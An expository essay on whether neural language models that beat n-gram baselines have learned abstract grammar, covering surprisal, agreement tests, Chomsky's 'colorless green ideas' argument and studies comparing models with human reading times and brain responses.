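# Whether neural language models that beat n-gram baselines have learned abstract grammar

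## N-gram models, recurrent networks and the argument in outline

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The oldest practical kind, the n-gram model, bases these probabilities on how often words followed one another in a large collection of text. A recurrent neural network instead processes a sentence word by word, updating a numerical record of what has come so far. In the 2010s these networks became clearly better than n-gram models at predicting text, and often better at predicting how long people spend reading each word. They also responded to grammatical errors that n-gram models miss. Many researchers took these results as a sign that the networks had learned abstract grammar, meaning rules about categories such as subject and verb, and not only which particular words tend to occur together. It is less clear whether that conclusion follows.

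Jurafsky and Martin (2026) recount in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that Andrei Markov used n-grams in 1913 to predict vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and that Claude Shannon applied them to English words in 1948. From 1956, Noam Chomsky argued that such models, however useful to engineers, could not fully model what people know about grammar. No doubt partly for that reason, researchers still use n-gram models to find out what word counts can achieve without grammar.

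The answer also matters to linguists, some of whom hold that children could not learn certain rules from the speech around them and so must be born with some knowledge of grammar. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) challenges that view, arguing that if a network that starts from random settings learns such a rule from text alone, the case for inborn knowledge of that rule weakens.

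### Counting words

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one preceding word and a trigram model uses two. Suppose the whole training corpus, the text that supplies the counts, consists of three sentences:

- the key opens the door
- the keys are old
- the door is old

The word "the" occurs four times. Twice the next word is "door", once it is "key" and once "keys". To get a bigram probability, divide the count of the pair by the count of its first word:

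P(door | the) = 2/4 = 0.5

P(key | the) = 1/4 = 0.25

A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding words. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so if "door" has a probability of 1/2 after "the" and "key" has a probability of 1/4, their surprisals are 1 bit and 2 bits. Halving the probability adds one bit, and a word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero.

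The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, including the step of ending the sentence. For "the key opens the door", this is 1/4 (for "key") × 1/2 (for "door") × 1/2 (for stopping after "door", since the corpus also contains "door is"); every other step is certain. The result is 1/16, or a total surprisal of 4 bits. The ungrammatical "the key opens the door is old" also gets 1/16. Every pair of neighbouring words in it occurs in the corpus, and a bigram model uses no other information. The grammatical "the key is old" gets a probability of zero, and so an infinite surprisal, because "is" never follows "key" in the corpus. A person would use the fact that "key" and "door" are both singular nouns, but the counts contain no such categories.

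Smoothing eliminates zero probabilities by moving a little probability from sequences that occurred in the corpus to sequences that did not. Backing off does this by shortening the context. If "key is" never occurred in the corpus, the model uses the overall frequency of "is" instead, usually with a penalty.

A longer window brings in more context but makes unseen sequences far more common. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of Shakespeare, whose works contain fewer than 900,000 words, with a vocabulary of about 29,000. That vocabulary allows about 844 million bigrams and 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word sequences, nearly all of which Shakespeare never wrote. So most n-gram models have used sequences of no more than four or five words, although newer indexing methods can look up sequences of any length in trillions of words of text.

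Jurafsky and Martin point out that bigram counts reflect some facts about grammar, such as that the word after "eat" is usually a noun or an adjective and the word after "to" is usually a verb. But an n-gram model has no way to carry such a fact over from one word to another.

The standard score for a language model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. For a text of N words, it is the text's probability raised to the power −1/N, or equivalently 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits. In a language with only three words, "red", "blue" and "green", a model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration from the *Wall Street Journal*,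 a model that uses only word frequencies has a perplexity of 962, a bigram model 170 and a trigram model 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary.

### Carrying the context forward

A recurrent network represents each word as a list of numbers and its record of the sentence so far as another list, the state. In *RNNs and LSTMs*, another chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) write the basic update as

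*h*ₜ = *g*(*U h*ₜ₋₁ + *W e*ₜ)

Here *e*ₜ stands for the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ for the old state and *h*ₜ for the new one. *U* and *W* are tables of weights, and *g* is a simple non-linear function, often one that squeezes its input into a fixed range. The new state therefore combines the old state with the current word. Another table of weights turns the new state into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and these scores are then converted into probabilities. Surprisal is, as before, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the word that came next.

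The weights start at random. As the network works through a corpus, an algorithm adjusts them to make the words that actually came next more probable, which lowers average surprisal. Nobody labels the nouns or subjects, but words that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar lists of numbers. This lets the network apply what it learned about one word to another, which the bigram model above could not do. If the lists for "key" and "door" are similar, training on "door is" can raise the probability of "is" after "key".

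A recurrent network's context has no fixed limit because each state depends on the one before it, back to the first word. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is". A 5-gram model must predict "is" from only "old and run down", whereas a recurrent network could still retain the fact that the subject was singular.

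A recurrent network could use information from much earlier in a text, but it doesn't have to. Its state has a fixed size however long the text grows, and Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, note that recalling arbitrary earlier material can require more information than such a state can hold. During training, the learning signal also tends to fade as it passes back through many steps, so in practice the state often reflects mostly recent words.

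The equation above describes the simple recurrent network, also called the Elman network after Jeffrey Elman's 1990 work. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with the fading signal by adding a separate memory. Gates, which are learned filters with values between 0 and 1, control how much the network erases from this memory, how much it adds and how much it uses for the current prediction. Most of the networks in the debate about grammar are LSTMs. In an echo state network, training adjusts only the weights that lead from the state to the output, while the input and recurrent weights keep their random starting values. Some early work on reading times used echo state networks.

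Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most large language models. A standard transformer uses a mechanism called attention to compute each prediction directly from the earlier words in a long window, without keeping a running state. Some newer designs still use recurrence, and RWKV and Mamba are the best known of these. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both among recent recurrent architectures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) calls RWKV a modern recurrent network but classes Mamba as a state-space model, a family with roots in control theory.

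Mamba-2 resembles the Elman network in how it updates its state. In the formula that *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives for this earlier model, the new state is the old state multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, plus a contribution from the current word. Unlike the Elman network, Mamba-2 applies no non-linear function to the old state, so engineers can train it on many positions at once. Large hybrid models now combine layers of this type with attention layers.

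### Comparing models with readers and with grammar

The claim about grammar rests on two kinds of evidence, both based on surprisal. The first is surprisal fit, the amount by which a model's surprisal values improve a statistical prediction of people's reading times or brain responses as they read ordinary text. Long or rare words take longer to read in any context, so researchers also include such factors in the prediction. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), for instance, uses word length, frequency and position.

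Suppose readers spend 220 milliseconds on "door" in "the key opens the door" and 270 milliseconds in "yesterday she painted the door". The word's length, frequency and position are the same in both sentences, so they cannot explain the extra 50 milliseconds. A model that gives "door" a higher surprisal in the second sentence can explain some of it. The model's surprisal fit is the sum of such improvements over thousands of words. Some studies use a simpler measure. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) correlates surprisal directly with each word's average reading time.

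The other sort of evidence comes from sentences that researchers write to test a model's grammar. *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects* (Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues, 2018) describes this approach as treating the network much like a participant in a psychology experiment, with surprisal in place of reading time. The simplest material is a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ as little as possible, one acceptable and the other not, for example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". "Cabinet" is an attractor, a noun between subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. If a model's predictions follow English agreement, "are" should have a lower surprisal than "is".

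Comparing "is" with "are" after the same phrase has a weakness, since the two verbs differ in overall frequency. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy therefore keep the verb constant and change the nouns. They compare the surprisal of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" and after "The key to the cabinets". A model that used only the previous word would get this comparison wrong, because "cabinets are" is much more probable than "cabinet are".

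A syntactic contrast is the more general term. It covers any comparison of sentences that differ in one grammatical property and otherwise match, and it may need more than two sentences. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, use sets of four to study the link between a word such as "what" and the empty position later in the sentence where a listener understands it. An asterisk marks the unacceptable sentences:

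| | Object present | Object missing |
|---|---|---|
| **that** | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | *I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. |
| **what** | *I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. |

Replacing "that" with "what" should raise surprisal when the object is present and lower it when the object is missing. The score is the change in surprisal in the left column minus the change in the right column. "What" might make all later words a little more surprising for reasons unrelated to the gap, and the subtraction removes any effect that is the same in both columns. A score of zero means the model's predictions do not connect "what" with the missing object.

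### The inference

The argument from these measurements to grammar has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network's surprisal values fit human reading better than those of an n-gram model.
2. The network shows larger surprisal differences than the n-gram model on grammatical contrasts.
3. Word co-occurrence could not produce these results.
4. So the network has learned abstract grammar.

Researchers rarely state the argument this directly. Linzen and colleagues wrote that success on agreement "would be highly suggestive" of an ability to master hierarchical structure, the grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy come close to premise 3 when they say that in the cabinet sentences, local word frequencies must give way to "a more global generalization that takes into account a larger linguistic context", but they claim only that a successful model's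 predictions are consistent with the generalisation that English speakers make.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about measurements, and anyone with the models, the reading data and the test sentences can check them, though premise 1 also needs some reason to think that reading times depend on grammar. Premise 3 is a different kind of claim, and the argument depends mostly on it. According to this premise, no learner using only facts about which words go together could do what the network does. An n-gram model is just one such learner, with a short window and no way to represent similarity between words.

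Linzen and colleagues give a simple example of what the argument leaves out. "France" is more probable in a sentence that begins with "Paris", however many words come between them. An n-gram model misses this connection when the gap exceeds its window. A recurrent network can learn it, but the connection isn't grammatical. A network that learned enough such associations might beat the n-gram model on reading times, and perhaps on some grammatical contrasts, without learning any rules about subjects and verbs. Premises 1 and 2 would then be true, but the conclusion would be false.

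## What would count as an abstract grammatical generalisation

Word counts contain more information than an n-gram model uses, as the link between "Paris" and "France" shows. Similarly, a network could learn some grammar, such as that "key" is a singular noun and "keys" a plural one, without learning anything about phrases. So "grammar or co-occurrence" covers at least five hypotheses about what a network has learned. Subject-verb agreement is a good test of them because each implies a different way of choosing between "is" and "are".

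### Five hypotheses

From the least abstract to the most abstract, they are:

1. Adjacent word pairs. The probability of the next word depends only on which word comes immediately before it.
2. Word associations at any distance. The probability depends on which particular words came earlier, and perhaps on how far back each one was, but on nothing else about them.
3. Sequences of word categories. Each word belongs to a category such as "singular noun", and the last few categories determine the probability of the next one.
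4. Linear rules. A rule picks out an earlier word by its category and its place in the word order, however far back it is. "Agree with the most recent noun" and "agree with the first noun" are both linear rules.
5. Rules over hierarchical structure. A rule picks out a word by its role in a phrase. In English, the verb agrees with the main noun of its subject, wherever that noun stands.

*Aggregate and mixed-order Markov models for statistical language processing* (Saul and Pereira, 1997) formalises one version of word association at a distance. Its mixed-order model has a separate table of word pairs for each distance, up to four words apart. To predict a word, the model starts from the word just before it. With a probability that depends on that word, it either predicts from it or moves back one word and repeats the choice. After training on newspaper text, the model was most likely to move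 back from prepositions and conjunctions, which are weak predictors of the next word. Such a model can learn that "keys" makes "are" more probable four words later. But every pair of words has its own entry, so the model would have to learn the same thing about "doors" separately.

Associations between nouns and verbs can also reveal the subject indirectly. In Linzen and colleagues' example, "People from the capital often eat pizza", only "people" makes sense as the subject of "eat". *The Autonomy of Syntax* (Adger, 2017) suggests that recurrent networks match number in roughly this way, by tracking which nouns are likely subjects of which verbs.

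A model of category sequences can handle new words if it can assign them a category. A model that uses only the previous category predicts a singular verb after any singular noun, so it gets "the keys to the cabinet are" wrong. A model with a longer window could get it right by storing the whole sequence of plural noun, preposition, article, singular noun and plural verb. But no window is long enough for every sentence. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, pointed out that any amount of material can come between "the man who" and the verb that agrees with "man". He also noted that "I saw a … house" stays grammatical with more adjectives in a row than anyone has ever used.

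Chomsky's own agreement rule refers to whole phrases. Slightly simplified, it is:

- sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase
- singular noun phrase → article + singular noun (+ prepositional phrase)
- plural noun phrase → article + plural noun (+ prepositional phrase)
- a verb takes its singular form after a singular noun phrase

The parts in parentheses are optional. "The keys to the cabinet" is a plural noun phrase because "keys" is plural, and it makes no difference whether "cabinet" is singular or plural. The label "noun phrase" never appears in the sentence. *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures* (Pullum, 2011) quotes a passage in which Chomsky wrote that symbols of this kind give phrase structure its "abstract" character.

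### What the hypotheses predict

The table shows which verb form each hypothesis favours after each of three sentence openings. The correct forms are "is", "are" and "has". The predictions for category sequences use a window of one category.

| Hypothesis | the key … | the keys to the cabinet … | the keys that the guard … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent word pairs | is, if "key is" occurred in training | is (wrong) | has, if "guard has" occurred in training |
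| Word associations at any distance | is | depends on whether "keys" or "cabinet" has the stronger association | depends on whether "keys" or "guard" has the stronger association |
| Sequences of word categories | is | is (wrong) | has |
| Linear rule: most recent noun | is | is (wrong) | has |
| Linear rule: first noun | is | are | have (wrong) |
| Rule over hierarchical structure | is | are | has |

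Testing a model on "The key is" reveals little about what it has learned. The test can distinguish a model that learned word pairs from one that learned categories, but only if "key is" never occurred in training, as in the three-sentence corpus used earlier to illustrate bigrams. In that corpus, "is" and "are" occur once each, so a word-pair model that backs off to overall frequency has no preference. A model that puts "key" in the same category as "door" favours "is", because "door is" occurs in the corpus.

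The first-noun rule and the hierarchical rule predict "are" after "the keys to the cabinet", but word pairs, category pairs and the most-recent-noun rule do not. A phrase like "the keys that the guard has" separates the first two rules, because its first noun is not the subject of the next verb. Linzen and colleagues built test sentences around a similar contrast, between "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". Both phrases have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb should agree with "toys" in the first and "boy" in the second, so a rule that uses only the nouns must get one of them wrong.

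Someone could patch the first-noun rule by adding "unless the word 'that' follows it". The patched rule and both simpler linear rules fail on "In the drawer the keys to the cabinet are", because the subject is neither the first noun nor the last. Still, some linear rule, perhaps a very long one, will fit any finite list of sentences. No single sentence can therefore prove that the rule is hierarchical, but the case for a hierarchical rule gets stronger as the sentence types become more varied.

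Unlike the three openings, "The keys upstairs are" separates category pairs from the most-recent-noun rule. "Upstairs" has no number, so a model that looks back only one category has no information about whether the verb should be singular or plural, while the most-recent-noun rule selects "are" because "keys" is plural.

Word associations are the hardest to rule out because, with the right strengths, they can fit all three openings. One test is to swap the roles of the nouns. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "the cabinet for the keys is" contain the same two nouns, so a model that ignores word order and uses only the nouns must favour the same verb form in both. A model with a table for each distance could get both right by giving the more distant noun more weight, but it would then tend to choose "have" instead of "has" in "the keys that the guard has". Another test is to use meaningless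 sentences, whose words have few associations with each other.

Sentences that can distinguish between the rows of the table are rare in ordinary text. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural using only the common nouns before it. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was wrong only 4.2% of the time. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, it was wrong 46.4% of the time, close to chance. High overall accuracy on agreement is therefore compatible with nearly every row.

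### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky's best-known argument against statistical models of grammar compares two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky thought it fair to assume that nobody had ever used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the same words in reverse order, or any part of either string. He argued that a statistical model would therefore have to reject both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers read the first string with the intonation of a normal sentence and remember it fairly easily, while they read the reversed string like a list of unrelated words. Both are nonsense, so meaning can't explain the difference. Chomsky concluded that probabilistic models offer "no particular insight" into some central questions about syntax.

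The argument assumes that a model must give zero probability to anything it has never seen. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic syntax*, and Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, both call this a mistake. Pereira notes that a smoothing method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good was published in 1953. Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005), in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, found that people do not depend on familiar word pairs either, since those who had learned an artificial grammar could recognise grammatical sequences made of pairs that never occurred in their training.

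Smoothing alone doesn't help much here, though. The two strings contain the same five words, so a model that falls back on the frequency of each word gives them the same score. *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* (Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, 2018) reports that a trigram model makes Chomsky's sentence only about 38 times more probable than its reverse. Pereira got a ratio of about 200,000 from a bigram model with 16 hidden word classes, of a type that he and Saul had developed, although Pullum credits the result to Good–Turing smoothing.

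The model predicts the next word in two steps. It assigns the current word to a class and then uses only the class to predict what follows. Because a word can belong to several classes to different degrees, the model adds up the possibilities:

P(next word | current word) = Σ P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

Suppose "key" belongs to class A with probability 0.9 and class B with probability 0.1. The word "is" follows class A with probability 0.2 and class B with probability 0.001. The probability of "is" after "key" is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.18. The corpus need not contain "key is", as long as "key" comes before some of the same words as other members of class A.

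The model learns its classes from the corpus, without labels. For each pair of neighbouring words, the training algorithm calculates how probable each class is as the link between them. It then treats these probabilities as fractional counts, uses them to update both sets of probabilities in the formula, and repeats the process. Saul and Pereira ran 32 rounds. With their vocabulary of 60,000 words, a full table of word pairs would have 3.6 billion entries, whereas a model with 16 classes has fewer than two million parameters. The model cannot store each pair separately, so what it learns about one word also affects its predictions for others.

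This makes the model partly abstract as well as statistical. All its numbers come from counts of word pairs, but it generalises through classes that appear nowhere in the text. In Saul and Pereira's 32-class version, "can", "could", "may", "should", "will" and "would" shared a class. But "price" and "prices" shared another class, and a model that relied on that class alone could not learn that one takes "is" and the other "are". Since words can belong to several classes, some of the difference may survive in the others. Even with perfect classes, the model would favour "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", because it looks back only one word.

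A single pair of strings is also weak evidence. Sprouse and colleagues asked people to compare all 120 orders of Chomsky's five words, two at a time, and calculated an acceptability rating for each order. After correction for word frequency and length, the trigram model's probabilities explained 10% of the variation in these ratings, and a recurrent network's explained 20%. People rated three orders above Chomsky's original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

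Adger accepts Pereira's calculation but replies that nobody would take such a bigram model as a model of grammaticality. He argues that speakers treat the two strings as different in kind, whereas a statistical model only assigns one a lower probability than the other. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) connects probability with grammar without equating them. It proposes that a string's probability depends both on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the string expresses that message grammatically. GPT-2, an early transformer, assigns "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually talk about just one moon. No probability cut-off would classify both strings correctly. But if two strings convey nearly the same message and only one contains an error,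 the difference in their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

This supports Chomsky's view that grammatical does not mean probable, but not his view that probability is uninformative about grammar. It also limits what we can conclude from Pereira's ratio. Reversing five words breaks many regularities at once, so we cannot tell from a ratio of 200,000 which of them the model had learned.

### Learning grammar from counts

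Pereira's larger point was that grammar and statistics are compatible. A program can estimate the probability of a grammatical rule just as it estimates the probability of a word pair. If one in ten noun phrases in a corpus contains a prepositional phrase, the rule for such noun phrases gets a probability of 0.1. By the late 1990s, researchers had built grammars of this kind that could analyse new sentences with high accuracy, although the programs needed a correct analysis of every training sentence. Piantadosi goes further in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, arguing that today's language models implement genuine theories of language, including representations of syntactic structure. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether a network has learned grammar or "just statistics".

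That seems right about the method of learning, but two models that learn from the same statistics can still learn different things. Pereira himself wrote that grammars and simpler word models contain "rather different" kinds of association. The grammars he discusses link words through a hidden analysis of which word depends on which, while a bigram model links them only through their order.

The difference shows up in new cases, as in an experiment that Adger ran with Culbertson. English speakers learned an artificial language that used English words but put modifiers after the noun. They trained on phrases with one modifier, such as "boxes three" or "boxes big", and then had to translate phrases with two, such as "three big boxes". If people store English word order as a sequence of categories, with numerals before adjectives, they should say "boxes three big". If they store it as a structure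 in which the adjective is closer to the noun than the numeral is, they should say "boxes big three". The participants overwhelmingly chose the order that kept the adjective next to the noun. They could have picked up either kind of knowledge from the English they had heard, so the result is evidence of what they had learned but not of how they learned it.

Recurrent networks likewise learn only from the statistics of text, but this does not settle which of the five hypotheses describes them. Category sequences and linear rules are abstract enough to extend to new words, but only the hierarchical rule also extends correctly to new sentence types. People usually mean the hierarchical rule when they say that a network has learned abstract grammar.

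### One concept of number

A network could follow the hierarchical rule for "is" and "are" and still have a narrow skill. English also marks number in "this key" and "these keys", in "has" and "have", and in "itself" and "themselves", and a network might learn each pattern separately. A strong claim of abstraction requires evidence that the network uses a single distinction between singular and plural for all of them. Linguists apply a similar standard to their own theories. Lightfoot (2002), in an introduction to *Syntactic Structures*, writes that the same units recurred in several of Chomsky's grammatical operations, which suggested that the units captured genuine generalisations.

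Suppose the made-up noun "dax" appears in a network's training data only in the phrase "these dax". If the network has learned one concept of number, it should assign a higher probability to "the dax are" than to "the dax is", and to "the dax hid themselves" than to "the dax hid itself". A network that has learned each pattern separately would have no basis for either preference. Tests of transfer between constructions measure this difference.

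The network should also be able to track the grammatical number of more than one subject at a time. In "the keys that the guard has are on the table", "has" agrees with "guard" and "are" agrees with "keys". Chomsky observed that there is no grammatical limit to how many such clauses speakers can place one inside another, although people soon lose track in practice.

Perfect accuracy is too strict a test, because people sometimes say things like "The key to the cabinets are on the table". Adger regards these errors as slips in processing, not evidence of a different rule, partly because no known language bases agreement on the nearest noun, even though such errors could have pushed languages in that direction. Researchers have no such independent evidence about a network. If it makes the same mistake, it may have a hierarchical rule that sometimes fails or a most-recent-noun rule that usually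 works. To tell which, researchers have to compare its error rates on sentences where the two rules agree and sentences where they conflict.

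## Whether a better fit to human reading shows grammatical structure

Surprisal fit, the subject of premise 1, measures how well a network's predictions account for human reading times, whereas an agreement test checks those predictions against a rule of English. Surprisal fit can be evidence about grammar only if grammar affects reading times enough to show up in an average over thousands of ordinary words.

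### How researchers measure surprisal fit

Eye-tracking cameras record where a reader's eyes rest and for how long. A common measure is first-pass time, the time the eyes spend on a word before first leaving it. Go-past time also includes any time spent rereading earlier words before the eyes move beyond the current word.

The analysis begins with a regression, a formula that predicts each reading time as a weighted sum of several factors, with weights estimated from the data. Frank and Bod, in the *Supplementary material* to a 2011 article, list seven factors: the word's length, its frequency, its position in the sentence, its probability given the previous word, its probability given the next word, and whether the reader's eyes landed on the previous word and on the next one. In their regression, each extra letter adds about 5.7 milliseconds to the first-pass time of an average word. The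 regression also includes an adjustment for each reader and each word, because some people read slowly and some words take longer for reasons the seven factors don't account for.

The researchers then add a language model's surprisal as one more factor and estimate all the weights again. They measure the improvement with deviance, which is −2 times the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to the observed reading times. Lower is better, so:

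surprisal fit = deviance without surprisal − deviance with surprisal

If adding surprisal raises the log probability from −1,000 to −995, the deviance falls from 2,000 to 1,990, so the fit is 10. Surprisal values unrelated to human reading would also reduce the deviance a little by chance, but they would reduce it by more than 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

Surprisal values from different models tend to be correlated, so researchers put two models' values in the same regression to test whether one helps predict reading times beyond the other. They might start with a grammar's surprisal and measure how much adding a network's surprisal reduces the deviance, then repeat the test in the opposite order. If adding the network's surprisal improves the fit but adding the grammar's does not, the grammar doesn't detectably help predict reading times beyond what the network provides.

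One of the seven factors is a word's bigram probability, meaning its probability given the previous word. So as long as those probabilities are accurate, a language model should get no credit for simple bigram effects.

### Random networks and newspaper editorials

Frank and Bod used this method to test whether readers rely on hierarchical structure when they anticipate what comes next. If readers do, models with hierarchical structure should fit reading times better than models without it.

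The models in this experiment predicted grammatical categories, not words. For "the wonders of broadband are", they received roughly "article, plural noun, preposition, singular noun, present-tense verb". There were 45 categories in all. This removed word meanings, along with associations between particular words such as "Paris" and "France", and left a contest between category sequences and hierarchical rules. All the models learned from 49,208 sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* that linguists had already analysed into phrases, although only the grammars used the phrases. There were 21 models:

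- seven Markov models, which are n-gram models over categories, with contexts of one, two or three categories and various smoothing methods
- eight phrase-structure grammars
- six echo state networks, with between 100 and 600 units in the state

The eight grammars differed in how much of the surrounding structure could affect a rule's probability. To predict a category, a program adds up the probabilities of the possible analyses of the sentence so far. For example, the probability of a singular noun after "article, plural noun, preposition" is the total probability of all sentences that begin "article, plural noun, preposition, singular noun", divided by the total probability of all sentences that begin with the first three categories.

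The reading times came from the Dundee corpus, for which 10 people read 51,501 words of British newspaper editorials. Readers skipped nearly half the words. After removing these and some other cases, such as words next to punctuation, Frank and Bod had 191,380 reading times.

Surprisal from all 21 models improved the prediction of first-pass times. The grammars predicted the text most accurately but did not predict reading times best. When Frank and Bod added the surprisal of the best network, which had 400 units, to a regression that already contained the best grammar's, the deviance fell by 7.56. Adding the grammar's surprisal to a regression that already contained the network's reduced it by only 0.95, well within the range of chance. The result was weaker for go-past times, where the network's contribution of 3.19 was just short of significance. The effects were also small. With both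 models in the regression, one extra unit of the network's surprisal was associated with about 1.1 milliseconds more first-pass time.

Frank and Bod concluded that hierarchical structure does not noticeably affect readers' expectations about upcoming words, though they allowed that it might matter in particular constructions such as "either … or".

For the argument about grammar in networks, the choice of network matters more than this conclusion about readers. Ordinary recurrent networks might learn hierarchical structure by adjusting their recurrent weights, so Frank and Bod used echo state networks, in which those weights stay random. The best network had about 18,000 trained weights, roughly the number of rules in the simplest grammar. Its input also consisted of co-occurrence statistics, with each category represented by how often it appeared next to every other category, relative to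 chance. Frank and Bod built three networks of each size and reported the one with the middle fit, so the result did not come from an unusually favorable set of random weights.

Such a network can still use distant context, but training could not reorganise its state around phrases. It still had the best fit of all the sequence models, including the n-gram models, although Frank and Bod directly compared it only with the grammar. In this case, premise 1 appears to be true and the conclusion is almost certainly false, at least if "abstract grammar" means rules over hierarchical structure.

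### Better controls, and grammars that include words

Fossum and Levy (2012), in *Sequential vs. Hierarchical Syntactic Models of Human Incremental Sentence Processing*, reanalysed the data that had shown the network's advantage over the grammars and found a weakness in the control factors. The bigram probabilities appeared to come from the Dundee corpus alone, and about 50,000 words of editorials are too few to represent a person's experience of English. When Fossum and Levy added word frequencies and bigram probabilities from three other collections of text, including the much larger British National Corpus, the best network and the best grammar no longer differed significantly.

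So good bigram counts seem to have contained most of what the network contributed beyond the grammar. The same could happen in any comparison between a neural network and an n-gram model. If the n-gram probabilities come from too little text, the network can appear to have learned something deeper when it has only estimated local word statistics more accurately.

Fossum and Levy also gave the grammars access to words. All nine resulting grammars improved on Frank and Bod's best network, reducing the deviance by between 6.96 and 23.45. The largest reduction came from the Berkeley grammar, which automatically divides categories such as "noun phrase" into finer ones. Adding Frank and Bod's network to each grammar still reduced the deviance slightly, by between 4.49 and 7.58.

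The comparison was uneven because the grammars now used words while the network still used only categories. Fossum and Levy left word-based sequence models for future work. In the same year, Fernandez Monsalve, Frank and Vigliocco computed surprisal over both words and categories, using recurrent networks as well as grammars (*Lexical surprisal as a general predictor of reading time*, 2012). Van Schijndel and Schuler returned to the Dundee corpus with a much stronger control, a 5-gram model, and found that hierarchical structure still significantly improved the prediction of reading times (*Hierarchic syntax improves reading time prediction*, 2015).

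Reading times therefore probably depend on hierarchical structure to some extent, as premise 1 requires. But the grammars in these studies got their structure from annotated sentences, so their success is evidence about readers and doesn't show that a network trained on plain text has learned the same structure.

### Brain responses to words

Reading times reflect many processes, including eye movements. Brain recordings offer a different measure of expectation, the N400. Electrodes on the scalp detect this negative voltage, which peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when context makes the word more predictable.

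In *The ERP response to the amount of information conveyed by words*, Frank, Otten and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain responses of 24 people as they read 205 sentences from little-known novels, one word at a time. They trained n-gram models, recurrent networks and phrase-structure grammars on about a million sentences from the British National Corpus. These recurrent networks learned all their weights, unlike the echo state networks. The word-based networks had the same design as those of Fernandez Monsalve and colleagues.

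The researchers first looked for relations between surprisal and six brain responses in half the participants, then checked the promising ones in the other half. Only the relation between word surprisal and the N400 held in both halves. They then compared the best model of each type as above, by adding one model's surprisal to a regression that already contained another's. The table shows how much this reduced the deviance, with asterisks marking significant reductions.

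| Surprisal added | Surprisal already included | All words | Content words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | recurrent network | 6.01* | 2.34 |
| recurrent network | n-gram model | 3.25 | 6.98* |
| n-gram model | grammar | 8.65* | 3.68 |
| recurrent network | grammar | 4.44* | 6.29* |
| grammar | n-gram model | 1.80 | 2.55 |
| grammar | recurrent network | 2.44 | 0.52 |

The grammar never made a significant contribution. For content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the network improved on the n-gram model and not the reverse. For all words together, the n-gram model improved on the network instead. Premise 1 therefore does not hold consistently, even within one experiment.

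Frank and colleagues took the result as further evidence that readers do not use hierarchical structure to anticipate words. Another explanation is that the N400 might have little to do with phrase structure, since many researchers think it reflects how easily people retrieve a word's meaning from memory. Still, researchers have linked three of the other five brain responses to syntax, and neither word surprisal nor category surprisal reliably predicted any of them.

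In *Hierarchical structure guides rapid linguistic predictions during naturalistic listening*, Brennan and Hale (2019) found evidence for hierarchy in brain activity recorded while people listened to a story. The story was the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which has 2,129 words and lasted about 12 minutes. They analysed data from 33 listeners who had passed a short quiz on it, and compared a trigram model, a simple recurrent network and a phrase-structure grammar, all of which predicted word categories.

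For content words, higher surprisal from the grammar went with a more negative voltage at the front of the head, from roughly 200 to 550 milliseconds after the word began. Neither sequence model had a reliable effect on content words in this first analysis. Brennan and Hale then tested six combinations of electrodes and time windows. In four of them, adding the grammar's surprisal to both sequence models improved the prediction, though again only for content words. The sequence models also improved on the grammar in several cases, so listeners may use both kinds of information.

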